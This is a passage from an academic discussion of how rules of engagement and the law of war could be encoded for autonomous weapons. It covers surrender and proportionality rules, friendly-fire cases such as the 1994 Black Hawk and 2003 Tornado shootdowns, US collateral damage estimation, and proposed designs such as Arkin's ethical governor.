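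The indicators can mislead. *Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014), a paper by a US Air Force officer, describes how the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that military aircraft also used, and it was flying straight towards the ship. The captain had less than four minutes to decide, and reports conflicted on whether the airliner was descending, although the ship's own system had recorded a steady climb.

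Much also depends on how broadly soldiers read the term. An investigator told Gaston (2017) that the way American troops in particular used self-defence and hostile intent was one of the main causes of civilian casualties from 2011 to 2012. A British soldier warned that a very narrow reading would get more soldiers killed.

The example rule avoids this judgement because it concerns a type of vehicle. Similarly, American lawyers say that declaring a force hostile shifts the basis for attack "from conduct to status". But conduct still matters as an exception. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, troops may not attack members of a declared hostile force who are surrendering, or who are out of action through wounds or sickness.

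### Three articles that can defeat a permission

The best-known statement of that exception is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions. Most countries have ratified it, but the United States has not. Three of its provisions can make an attack unlawful even when the attack meets every condition in a rule like 30A.

Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. It covers people whom the attacker recognises as such and people whom the attacker should have recognised in the circumstances, so failing to look is no excuse. For a person p in situation s, the definition fits on one line:

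HorsDeCombat(p, s) if Captured(p, s) or Surrendering(p, s) or Incapacitated(p, s), and not Hostile(p, s), and not Escaping(p, s)

This exception has its own exceptions, just as a potato in the tailpipe doesn't stop a car that has two tailpipes. A man with his hands up is protected unless he reaches for the launch controls. The list is also finite, which counts against the idea that exceptions to a permission go on forever. The open-ended item is surrender, which the treaty defines as clearly expressing an intention to surrender. That phrase covers white flags, raised hands, dropped rifles and radio messages, but it is hard to test because recognising surrender requires knowing what people mean by what they do.

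Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that it understood the rule to apply only where substantial doubt remained after the available information had been assessed.

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack under way if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The model checklist by Cole and colleagues reflects this duty. Its ten questions lead to the verdict "attack permitted", followed by an instruction to keep watching and to reassess if circumstances change. The example rule has no condition that would make the drone divert a missile in flight.

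None of the checklist's ten questions covers whether the people at the target have surrendered. A trained officer would probably check for this when answering the first question, about authority to attack, but a program that worked through the printed questions would not.

### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers were arguing about such gaps in rules long before anyone proposed to automate the rules. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is unclear. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases, which somebody has to decide.

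The term "missile launcher" has doubtful cases too, such as a truck that carries spare missiles but can't fire them, or a launcher that mechanics have stripped for parts. A sharper camera wouldn't help to classify either, because the doubt is about what the term covers. The phrase "visual means" in the Sanremo rules on identification is similarly unclear. Cole and colleagues specified that it includes binoculars, telescopes and periscopes, but left open whether it includes software that analyzes camera images.

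Surrender raises a different kind of difficulty, because a launcher whose crew has surrendered is still clearly a launcher. Lon Fuller made the equivalent point against Hart in 1958. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but if some patriots want to mount a Second World War military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, it is hard to say whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park forbids it.

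Hart had already described rules of this kind in *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights* (1949). A law student who learns that a valid contract needs at least two parties, an offer and an acceptance must also learn what can defeat a contract that meets those conditions, such as fraud, threats or insanity. Hart called such concepts defeasible, and thought no list of necessary and sufficient conditions could replace the word "unless". The permission in rule 30A is defeasible in this sense, because it holds unless something in the law or in higher orders defeats it.

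Such rules can still be useful. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave the example of someone who breaks a promise to visit a friend in order to look after someone dangerously ill. Nobody could list all the good reasons for breaking a promise, but there is still a rule that people should keep their promises, and usually no exception applies. Hart replied to sceptics that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule". Most cars at the park gate are clearly vehicles and are not there to be displayed on pedestals. Likewise, most launchers in a war zone belong to the enemy and have crews who intend to fire them.

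This reply is convincing for rules that people apply, because the person at the gate can usually tell when a case is odd. An ambulance with its siren on makes the keeper stop and think, even if the rule doesn't mention ambulances. The example drone, however, checks its five conditions the same way whether the launcher is ordinary or odd. If one permitted strike in 200 met an unlisted exception, the rule would be right 99.5% of the time, but about five of every 1,000 strikes would be ones the commander would have stopped. Park authorities can add a clause about ambulances after the first complaint, but an armed force that discovers exceptions this way learns of each one only after a wrong strike.

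### What the example rule leaves out

Each row of the table describes a morning on which all five conditions of the example rule hold.

| What is true at 05:10 | Why the commander would call off the strike | What the drone would have to detect |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher's crew are standing beside it with their hands up | Article 41 protects them | A gesture of surrender |
| A column of refugees is walking past | The rule checks for protected objects, such as hospitals, but not for people | People, and whether they are civilians |
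| The drone's own army captured the launcher at 04:30 | It is no longer an enemy weapon | Who is driving it |
| An allied unit with the same model has taken a wrong turn into the area | The launcher belongs to a friend | Markings, or a reply to an electronic query |
| A ceasefire began at 05:00 | The government has agreed to stop attacks | News that the drone can't receive without its link |

In the first row, the launcher is still a lawful target, and Article 41 protects only the crew. But the crew are leaning on the launcher, so a missile can't destroy it without harming them.

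A drafter could add a clause for each row. The refugees are the most serious omission and should have been in the rule from the start. The ceasefire clause would be easy to write, but the drone could not check it while its link is down. Even all five clauses would not cover a crew that has arranged with the commander's own intelligence service to defect at dawn with the launcher, or international inspectors escorting the launcher to be scrapped.

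As with McCarthy's rowboat, the fact that people keep finding examples is evidence that exceptions are open-ended, but it isn't proof. The evidence is weaker for legal exceptions, which fall under a few general articles that a drafter could easily copy out. It is stronger for the reasons a commander or government might have for sparing a lawful target, because no such text covers them and they change from week to week. A clause that forbade any strike "the law forbids or the commander would not want" would cover every exception, but the drone couldn't test it. When the rules are limited to conditions a drone can test, exceptions do seem open-ended in practice.

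### Defaults that point opposite ways

If nobody can list the exceptions, the logicians' remedy is to assume that none is present. The law of war starts from the opposite assumption about people. Both can be written in the form that Reiter gave to default rules:

By default, the planner concludes that no civilian is near a launcher if this is consistent with the facts.

Under Article 50(1), a person is presumed to be a civilian if the facts are consistent with that.

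Suppose the drone's camera shows one figure beside the launcher, too blurred to classify. Under the planner's default, no civilian is near, so the figure must be a soldier, but under Article 50(1) the figure counts as a civilian. Each conclusion blocks the other default, which gives two extensions, and a cautious reasoner accepts neither. Thielscher's method of ranking assumptions can settle the conflict by putting the legal default first, so that the software treats the figure as a civilian.

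Ranking the defaults leaves two difficulties. The first is that "consistent with the facts" is a much easier test to meet than doubt. Almost any camera image of a person is consistent with that person being a civilian, even if they appear to be wearing a uniform, so the rule taken literally would nearly always stop an attack on people. Somebody has to choose a threshold. The example rule sets one of 90% for vehicles, but no article of the treaty gives a number that would show whether that is high enough.

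The other difficulty is that the legal default applies only to a person the drone has detected. If smoke hides the figure, the facts contain no person p to whom Article 50(1) could apply, so nothing overrides the planner's default. A designer who wanted the software to act in the spirit of the law would need a further default that assumes civilians are present wherever the camera can't see the ground.

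### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a political adviser. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation, which kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area to protect the Kurds.

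The US Congress later had its investigative office, the GAO, review the Air Force's inquiry. The GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) relates that the fighters were searching the zone for hostile aircraft when their radar picked up two helicopters. The pilots tried and failed to identify them electronically, and reported two unidentified contacts to the crew of the radar aircraft controlling the flights. That crew knew Black Hawks were in the area but didn't mention it.

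The pilots then had to identify the helicopters by eye. Each made a single pass, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing the markings. The lead pilot took them for Hinds, a Soviet-made type that Iraq flew. The second pilot could not positively identify them but did not tell the leader. The standing orders also required pilots to report any unknown aircraft to an officer aboard the radar plane, who had the authority to stop the attack. The pilots did not do this, although the director of operations had repeated the requirement about a week earlier, after other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an interception.

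The decisive condition, that the helicopters be hostile, was therefore on the list, but the pilots misjudged it. They could have checked it by flying closer or by asking the right officer. Their mistake explains the deaths without any unforeseen exception, so the incident is poor evidence for the qualification problem. It does support the point that even a complete list doesn't protect anyone from people who misapply it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in Technology and Society by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a robotics professor, uses the case to make that point and cites an investigation that found 130 human errors behind the incident.

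Trsek argued that an autonomous weapon would almost certainly not have skipped a required step. That is fair for the report to the radar plane, since a program that has to send a message before firing will send it. He was more cautious about recognition. Black Hawks with external fuel tanks look like Hinds with weapon pods, and he accepted that a machine's sensors might have made the same mistake. He expected the machine to do better because a commander could set a confidence level below which it would not fire. But that threshold would not prevent an attack if the machine misidentified the target with high confidence.

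### A Tornado over Kuwait

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army crew followed its rules of engagement and shot down a British Tornado, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew operated a battery of Patriot missiles, which defend against aircraft and other missiles.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and displayed it as coming straight at the crew. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. The track met all the criteria, and they fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that they had complied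 with their rules of engagement, and a defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following those rules.

The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's descent fit them. Its reply equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, and the cockpit display didn't warn the crew. A second, unencrypted kind of query might have identified the aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and knew little about what else was in the sky.

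Unlike the F-15 pilots, the crew judged the listed conditions correctly. The rules let them fire on a track that met the criteria and did not reply, and made no exception for a friendly aircraft whose equipment had failed. The inquiry concluded that the rules were "not robust enough" to keep a friendly aircraft from being mistaken for a missile and attacked. The crew also had no good way to verify that the track was hostile in the minute available, without the codes or a wider air picture.

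Planners had already considered the missing exception, however. They knew that reply equipment could fail and had written procedures for it, but these relied on the aircrew knowing about the fault. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's equipment after take-off and installing a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. Both measures would make a missing reply better evidence that an aircraft was not friendly, without adding a clause to the Patriot's rules. The accident shows that a force can overlook an exception its own members have already thought of, which is a weaker claim than that exceptions are endless.

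In both incidents, people treated the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy. This default assumption is only as reliable as the friendly side's equipment. A broken device or an obstructed view makes an attack more likely, as with the example drone's assumption about unseen hospitals.

### Training and the commander's intent

Armed forces know that their rules have gaps, and they rely on people to fill them. According to the American standing rules, ROE guide commanders' decisions and "can never substitute for their sound judgment". The rules are also meant to explain enough of the policy behind them for commanders to deal with unforeseen situations. When deciding how to use force, commanders must consider the mission, the current situation and the higher commander's intent, a statement of what the operation is for. Cole and colleagues likewise suggest that political leaders explain their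 aims in plain language, so that commanders can respond as events develop.

A stated purpose lets people work out exceptions that nobody wrote down. Suppose the commander's intent is to stop missile attacks on a port. A pilot who learns that friendly troops have captured the launcher can see that destroying it would not protect the port, although the ROE don't mention captured launchers. Intent can only narrow what the rules allow, since commanders may not loosen the ROE they receive. A pilot who misreads the intent and holds fire may let an enemy launcher escape, and people at the port can die as a result, but the pilot will not have made an unlawful attack.

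Training gives soldiers practice in such judgements. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* recommends acted scenarios over classroom teaching. In one, role players approach a checkpoint calmly, become agitated and may start shooting. In another, someone tries to steal packaged meals, which soldiers may protect only with non-deadly force. The person then threatens a soldier's life, and deadly force becomes permissible. Soldiers may also carry a card that summarises the rules, but in a crisis they won't have time to read it and must rely on what they have learned. The model card for armed conflict by Cole and colleagues has the permission to attack on the front and, on the back, the instruction not to attack people who surrender.

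This works well for an unlisted exception if someone sees the situation correctly and has time to think. It did not help the Black Hawks, because the pilots who attacked them believed they were Iraqi Hinds and had no reason to ask whether an attack would serve the purpose of the operation. Training contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that a short delay would probably have been enough for the computer to reclassify the aircraft as its flight path changed.

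The example drone lacks the understanding of higher-level intent that the 2017 British definition required, so someone has to turn the commander's purpose into conditions before takeoff. A pilot who knows the aim is to protect the port needs no separate instruction about captured launchers, but the drone will strike one unless a drafter has written an exception for that case.

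## Indirect harm and the rules on proportionality and precaution

The surrendering crew, the captured launcher and the column of refugees are all facts about the situation before a strike. The law of war also prohibits a strike on a lawful target if the attacker should expect it to do too much harm to civilians. Somebody therefore has to predict what will be true in Do(strike(v), s), the situation after the strike, including the indirect effects.

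### Two duties of the attacker

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker may expect from it would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This is the rule of proportionality. In the notation of the example rule:

Permitted(strike(v), s) only if not Excessive(expected civilian harm of strike(v) in s, expected advantage of strike(v) in s)

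Article 57(2)(a) sets out the precautions that planners must take. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, summarise them as three duties. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack that would break the rule of proportionality. The second duty applies even when the harm would not be excessive, so a planner who could destroy the launcher just as surely with a smaller warhead should use the smaller one. Bruun and colleagues also list these duties under customary law, and American targeting instructions contain the same test for excessive harm.

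Under both articles, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the attacker could expect, not on the outcome. If a missile kills twenty people in a cellar that nobody could have known about, the attacker has not broken the rule of proportionality. An attacker who expected to kill twenty people for a trivial gain has broken it, even if everyone survives.

### How far "expected" harm extends

For many years, lawyers applied Article 51(5)(b) only to harm within some distance of the point of impact. In *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Robert Kolb reports that legal writing and military practice have been moving away from that narrow reading. (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war.) Under the wider reading, commanders must also consider harm that reaches people elsewhere or later through a chain of causes.

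One of Kolb's clear cases is Aleppo in Syria, a city in a dry region that got its drinking water from a station outside the city. An attack on a military target near the station might damage the station or its aqueducts and cut off the city's water. The harm is three steps from the explosion, but Kolb thinks that even "an untalented commander" would foresee it.

The treaty's wording supports the wider reading, because it applies "direct" only to the military advantage, not to the harm. Orr, writing for the campaign group Center for Civilians in Conflict, adds that evidence of knock-on effects, especially in cities, is now so extensive that commanders can hardly call them unforeseeable.

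The case for a narrower reading is that causal chains have no natural end and a commander's predictions become less reliable with each step. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which takes a middle position, commanders should count patients who would die soon after an attack because their hospital lost power, but need not consider remote harms. Some consequences fall outside the rule on either reading. Just Security explains, for example, that if the enemy executes prisoners in revenge for an attack, those deaths do not count because the attack's physical effects did not cause them.

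Supporters of the wider reading also accept limits. Kolb counts only death, injury and physical damage, so he would not count a town's loss of television for a few hours. He also holds that a commander who is unsure whether the harm will be excessive may go ahead. In one of his cases, taken from a military exercise, a commander attacks a target near a power station, expecting that any light damage to the station would be repaired quickly. But the enemy has no spare parts, and civilians suffer far more than the commander expected. Kolb concludes that the commander did not break the rule. In the logicians' terms, the commander assumed by default that repairs would be possible, and the law excuses such an assumption if it was reasonable.

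The wider reading is more convincing because distance is a poor guide to what a commander can predict. A commander may be certain that a town ten kilometres away will lose its water supply, yet not know who is in the house next to the target.

### Iraq's power grid in 1991

The best-known chain of this kind began when the American-led coalition attacked Iraq's electricity system from the air in the Gulf War. According to Kolb, the attacks cut the country's power capacity to 15% of its pre-war level. Hospitals could treat fewer patients and could not keep enough vaccine cold. Sewage works could no longer treat or dispose of raw sewage, so it polluted the rivers that many Iraqis drank from, and people fell ill.

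Each link in this chain is a causal law of the kind Thielscher used, and each has its own condition. For example, losing power stops a sewage pump if the pump has no working generator, and polluted water makes people ill if they can't boil it. A program with these laws could derive the illness from the attack in a few steps.

The number of deaths would have been harder to derive, and researchers still disagree about it. Kolb repeats an estimate of about 70,000. Beth Daponte, a demographer at the US Census Bureau, had reached the same figure soon after the war for deaths caused by damage to power, water and medical services, and she later raised it to 111,000. A 1992 household survey in the *New England Journal of Medicine* estimated about 46,900 excess deaths among children under five in the first eight months of 1991. But in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued from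 later surveys that there had been no major rise in Iraqi child mortality after 1990.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the power cuts. Trade sanctions kept out medicines and spare parts during the same months, and the uprisings that followed the war did further damage. There is good evidence that the loss of power spoiled the water and weakened the hospitals, but only weak evidence of how many people died as a result.

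Kolb doubts that the attackers could have foreseen the long-term effects, because armed forces were not sufficiently aware of them in 1991. That is more plausible for the scale of the disease than for the first links in the causal chain, since the planners could have learned from any engineer that sewage pumps run on electricity. Kolb adds that such effects are now common military knowledge. A commander who ordered the same attacks today would therefore have a much weaker excuse. In effect, the law requires attackers to reason with the causal laws that a competent commander knows at the time, and commanders learn more of these laws with experience.

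### Estimating collateral damage step by step

American forces have a standard procedure for predicting civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a later version has replaced, builds it on five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
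3. Would a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause?
5. Is the harm excessive compared with the expected advantage, and must a higher commander decide?

To answer the middle three, an analyst works through up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for anything in it that needs protection. If there is nothing, the result is "low" and the analysis can usually stop. If there is something, the analyst moves to the next level, where the area is generally smaller but the attacker has less choice of weapon. For guided weapons, the levels are as follows:

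| Level | Basis of the hazard area | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general | Most guided weapons |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuse | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | A warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | That warhead, normally with a delayed fuse |
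| 5 | The areas from levels 3 and 4, used to count casualties | An attack, if the estimate is within a set limit |

At the first three levels, "low" means that a person standing unprotected at the edge of the area has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the threshold is slight damage to buildings, on the assumption that civilians are indoors.

The casualty estimate at level 5 comes from a formula, which the analyst applies to each building or outdoor site in the hazard area:

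Casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the site is and whether people there are indoors. Suppose a house has 1,500 square feet of floor and a quarter of it (375 square feet) is in the hazard area. If there are eight people per 1,000 square feet at night (an invented figure), the affected part holds three people. If the house is only in the outer half of the hazard area, the factor is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.75 casualties.

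The analyst adds up the estimates for all the sites, includes any human shields, and rounds up to a whole number. The analyst calculates separate totals for day and night and compares each with a cutoff value in the rules of engagement, so an attack may be acceptable only after dark. If every total is over the cutoff, the attack needs approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated the decision.

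### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned commanders not to treat these numbers as exact, and listed what the method does not cover. The method assumes weapons work as designed, so it excludes malfunctions. It also excludes people whose presence nobody can predict, such as passing drivers and pedestrians. Analysts must still count a crowd they have reason to expect, such as spectators at a parade.

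Secondary explosions are also excluded, because nobody can predict them consistently. This exclusion matters a great deal for the example rule, since a missile launcher may be carrying fuel and warheads. If the drafters chose 200 metres by looking up the effects of the drone's own missile, they didn't account for the launcher's missiles exploding.

The method also depends on answering the first question correctly. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that most incidents of collateral damage resulted from misidentified targets. If the "launcher" is actually a bus, an estimate of harm to bystanders can be accurate and still omit all the passengers.

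The procedure does trace some indirect harm. If an attack might release toxic chemicals, breach a dam or start an uncontrollable fire, specialist agencies model the consequences and the analyst adds their casualty estimates to the total. The procedure treats electricity differently. A power line that serves civilians counts as an object to protect, but if the attacker can't avoid damaging it and nothing else is at risk, the result is still "low". The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2009), in an earlier version, listed national power systems as a typical target with both military and civilian uses. For such a target, the formula counts the people inside the part of the building that the weapon affects.

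A power station with a small night shift would therefore get a small estimate, even if a million people depended on it for clean water. One question at level 1 is broad enough to include this harm, because it covers any severe effect on the population's health. But its examples are floods, fires and toxic releases, so an analyst would have to think of sewage unprompted.

### Effects-based operations

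Armed forces have been more ambitious about tracing the effects they wanted. In effects-based operations, planners start from the change they want in the enemy's behaviour and work back to the actions that should produce it. Supporters took the 1991 air campaign as a model because its planners had tried to shut down whole systems, including the power grid, without destroying every part of them. US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed doctrine and training, later expanded the idea into an elaborate method of representing an enemy country as a network of political, military, economic and social systems.

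In August 2008 General James Mattis, who then led the command, told it to stop using the method. He argued that the method required more knowledge of the enemy than anyone could have and depended on war being far more predictable than it is. He accepted that effects-based methods had been useful against what he called closed systems, where analysts can measure the effects.

Two Air Force colonels, Paul Carpenter and William Andrews, replied in 2009 that effects-based operations had proved effective in combat. They argued that people had misunderstood and overextended the idea, but that this was no reason to abandon it.

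The two sides were partly arguing about different causal chains. Engineers can trace a power failure through cables and pumps with some confidence, as the colonels' case requires. An attacker who expects a power cut to shut down the enemy's radars can also expect it to shut down the pumps. Mattis's objection is strongest where a chain runs through people's decisions, such as whether a government will surrender when it loses power. The objection does not excuse commanders for ignoring disease from untreated sewage, which spreads without anyone choosing to spread it.

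### Four drones and four bridges

When a crew bombs a building they have chosen, arguments about foreseeability mostly concern the knock-on effects. Bruun and colleagues point out that with autonomous weapons even the first effect may be hard to foresee, because the people who launch one don't necessarily know what it will hit, or where and when. A commander who launches several also has to foresee their combined effects.

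Suppose that a town lies on both sides of a river, with four bridges and one hospital, which is on the west bank. A commander sends out four drones under the example rule and adds a limit: no drone may make a strike that its software expects to kill more than two civilians. The software is unusually good. It has a map of the roads and a causal law that a burning wreck blocks the bridge it is on. It also has this state constraint about people on the east bank:

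CanReachHospital(s) if and only if Open(bridge 1, s) or Open(bridge 2, s) or Open(bridge 3, s) or Open(bridge 4, s)

At 05:10 each of the four drones detects a launcher crossing a different bridge. Each drone's software predicts that the blast will kill one civilian and that the wreck will block the bridge. It also calculates that ambulances can use the other three bridges, so it adds no deaths for the blocked road. Each drone's total is one death, which is within the limit, so all four fire.

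Now all four bridges are blocked, and nobody on the east bank can reach the hospital. Suppose ten patients die before engineers clear a road. The strikes have then killed fourteen civilians, although each drone's software predicted only one death, for a total of four.

The four deaths from the blasts are less troubling than the other ten. If one death is acceptable for one launcher, four deaths may be acceptable for four launchers, because the military advantage has grown with the harm. The other ten deaths resulted from the strikes in combination. No drone's estimate included them, because each program correctly calculated the effects of its own strike on the assumption that the other bridges would stay open.

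Thielscher's procedure would find the missing effect if it were given all four strikes. The hospital can still be reached after the first three wrecks, but the fourth cuts it off. A drone without a radio link has no information about the other strikes. Its software still represents situation s, while the fourth drone to fire is acting in Do(strike 3, Do(strike 2, Do(strike 1, s))). Before launch, the commander could prevent the deaths by putting one bridge off limits to all the drones, but only if somebody had considered the bridges together. Any launcher that crossed that bridge would then be spared.

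The American procedure would not necessarily prompt anyone to do so, because analysts total the casualties for one target at a time. Within a single facility, they give the target the highest rating of any aim point rather than adding the ratings together, so a target with three aim points at levels 2, 3 and 4 is rated level 4.

It is also unclear whether the law would have the commander weigh the four strikes together or separately. The rule of proportionality applies to "an attack". *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) discusses this term, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* on that report takes up the notion of an "attack as a whole". If the four strikes are one attack, the commander must weigh fourteen deaths against four launchers. If they are four attacks, it might seem that each involves one death and one launcher, and that the deaths of the ten patients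 count toward none of them.

Kolb's discussion of satellites suggests a better answer. Destroying one military satellite adds little to the debris already in orbit, but destroying many may create enough that serious damage to civilian satellites is foreseeable. Kolb also says the harm depends on whether civilians have a substitute for what they lost. Each bridge had substitutes only as long as the other drones did not destroy them, and the commander who sent all four drones knew that they might. The commander should therefore expect the combined harm, even if each strike is a separate attack.

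### Choosing the weapon and justifying the attack

In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman divided proportionality into two problems. The "easy" one is to minimise collateral damage by choosing the most suitable munition and aiming it accurately. The "hard" one is to decide whether to use force at all, given the harm it will do to civilians. They accepted that a robot might solve the easy problem but wanted accountable human commanders to decide the hard one, and they called for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting.

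The division matches the law fairly well. The easy problem corresponds to the duty to minimise harm in Article 57(2)(a), and the hard problem to the ban on excessive harm. But the easy problem is harder than its name suggests, because a planner has to compare the effects of all the available weapons to find the least harmful one, and a program can get those effects wrong, as the bridges show.

The hard problem also involves some prediction. One of Sharkey and Suchman's examples is whether a strike's effects on the local population will set back the attacker's own aims. Answering this means predicting consequences that depend on people's decisions, the kind of prediction Mattis thought least reliable.

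Predicting indirect harm to judge proportionality resembles the ramification problem, because the planner has to trace indirect effects and will get them wrong if a causal law is missing. Planners can correct the mistake from experience, as they did after 1991.

The word "excessive" raises a different difficulty. Suppose two officers agree on every fact about the plan for the four drones, including that fourteen civilians will die and that the launchers would otherwise fire on a port and kill about thirty soldiers. One thinks the civilian deaths are excessive and the other does not. A better model of bridges, hospitals or missiles would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about how much a civilian's life should weigh against a military gain.

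A computer can easily check whether estimated civilian deaths exceed a cutoff, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because the check doesn't compare the harm with the military advantage. With a cutoff of three, a strike that would kill two civilians to destroy an empty truck would pass the check, while one that would kill four to save a city would be referred to a higher authority.

The United States dropped the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that such values were still critical because they forced commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. Her argument works for a headquarters, where officers can discuss the specific target. If the number is in a drone's software, they have to discuss it before launch, when nobody knows which launcher the drone will find or who will be near it.

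## Programs that encode the rules of engagement, and the arguments against them

Rules of engagement, such as a casualty limit, have to be written as software before a drone can apply them. Researchers have proposed several kinds of program for this since 2009, and all of them have to handle cases that the people writing the rules did not list. The surrendering crew are a good test, because every condition of the example rule holds while they stand beside the launcher with their hands up. This section assumes that whoever wrote the rules for each program forgot about surrender.

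### The ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presents a design, a prototype and a demonstration of a program that restricts a weapon's use of force, much as a governor on a steam engine limits its speed. The ethical governor is a separate module between the weapon's planning software and its trigger. The planner can propose an attack for any reason, but the weapon fires only if the governor allows it.

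The governor tests each proposal against a set of constraints from the law of war and the ROE. Every constraint has a logical form, written either in ordinary propositional logic or in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Some constraints are prohibitions and others are obligations. With a for a proposed attack, the test is roughly this:

Permitted(a, s) only if a breaks no prohibition in s, and at least one obligation in s calls for a

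In Arkin and colleagues' design, a governor that blocks an attack must notify the planner, which can then look for another plan, and warn the operator that the attack might have broken a constraint.

In one scenario from Arkin's laboratory, a drone on a fixed route may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside certain zones. In the second zone it finds an enemy convoy, with a hospital nearby to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. Klincewicz quotes the scenario as saying that the governor determines that the attack satisfies the constraint "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Arkin used the example to show how the governor would then keep collateral damage low.

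The governor allows an attack only if an obligation calls for it, so it holds fire against any type of target that nobody listed. This is the right default for a weapon, but it doesn't protect the surrendering crew. The launcher is a listed target and no prohibition covers surrender, so the governor allows the strike. It guarantees only that an attack satisfies the constraints someone encoded.

### Formulas for the law of targeting

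Kwik, Zurek and van Engers presented a set of formulas for the law of targeting in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* at COINE 2022, a workshop on norms and ethics in systems of software agents. They described a hypothetical system that takes over a commander's whole targeting process, from sorting targets to choosing a weapon. They encoded only the law of war and left each armed force to add its own political and ethical requirements, because these vary between forces. Those requirements would include much of what rules of engagement contain.

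Their proportionality test compares incidental harm to civilians (IH) with military advantage (MA). For a decision D and a threshold p:

D is legal if IH(D) ÷ MA(D) ≤ p, and illegal otherwise

Two more formulas choose between options. If two targets offer about the same advantage, the system selects the one that endangers civilians less. To minimise harm, it selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. This second formula is a doubtful version of the legal duty. Suppose one attack scores 1 for harm and 10 for advantage, and a larger attack scores 3 and 40. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.075, so the formula requires the larger attack, which does three times the harm. The law might allow a commander to choose that attack, but wouldn't require it.

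One learned component predicts the possible results of each attack and their probabilities. Another, trained on examples that people scored by hand, scores each result for advantage and harm. Kwik and colleagues separated these components from the legal tests so that people could inspect the tests even if neural networks produced the inputs.

This design depends on a list of possible results, though not on a list of exceptions. Suppose that a strike on a launcher has an advantage of 10, that p is 0.5, and that the system predicts a 10% chance of a fire in a nearby house, with a harm score of 20. The expected harm is 2, the ratio is 0.2, and the strike is legal. Now add a 5% chance that the launcher's own warheads explode, with a harm score of 100. The expected harm rises to 7 and the ratio to 0.7, which makes the strike illegal. McCarthy's objection about sample spaces applies here too, because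 if the list leaves out exploding warheads, the system will use the first calculation and classify the strike as legal.

The surrendering crew would fare no better. They are soldiers, so their deaths don't add to the score for harm to civilians.

### Mission plans that a computer can check

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, modelled their software on the crew of a warship. The lowest level carries out single commands, such as turning the rudder. The middle level manages routine tasks, such as searching an area, and the top level does the work of a captain. Most ethical rules belong at the top level, which represents the mission as a flow chart of goals.

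Each goal in the chart has three exits: one for success, one for failure beyond recovery, and one for when the robot detects that continuing would break a constraint. The third exit might lead to a new goal, such as asking a human commander before using lethal force. Keeping it separate from failure is useful because impossible and forbidden actions call for different responses. For example, a robot with a dead engine may need to be retrieved, while one about to hit a hospital needs to stop.

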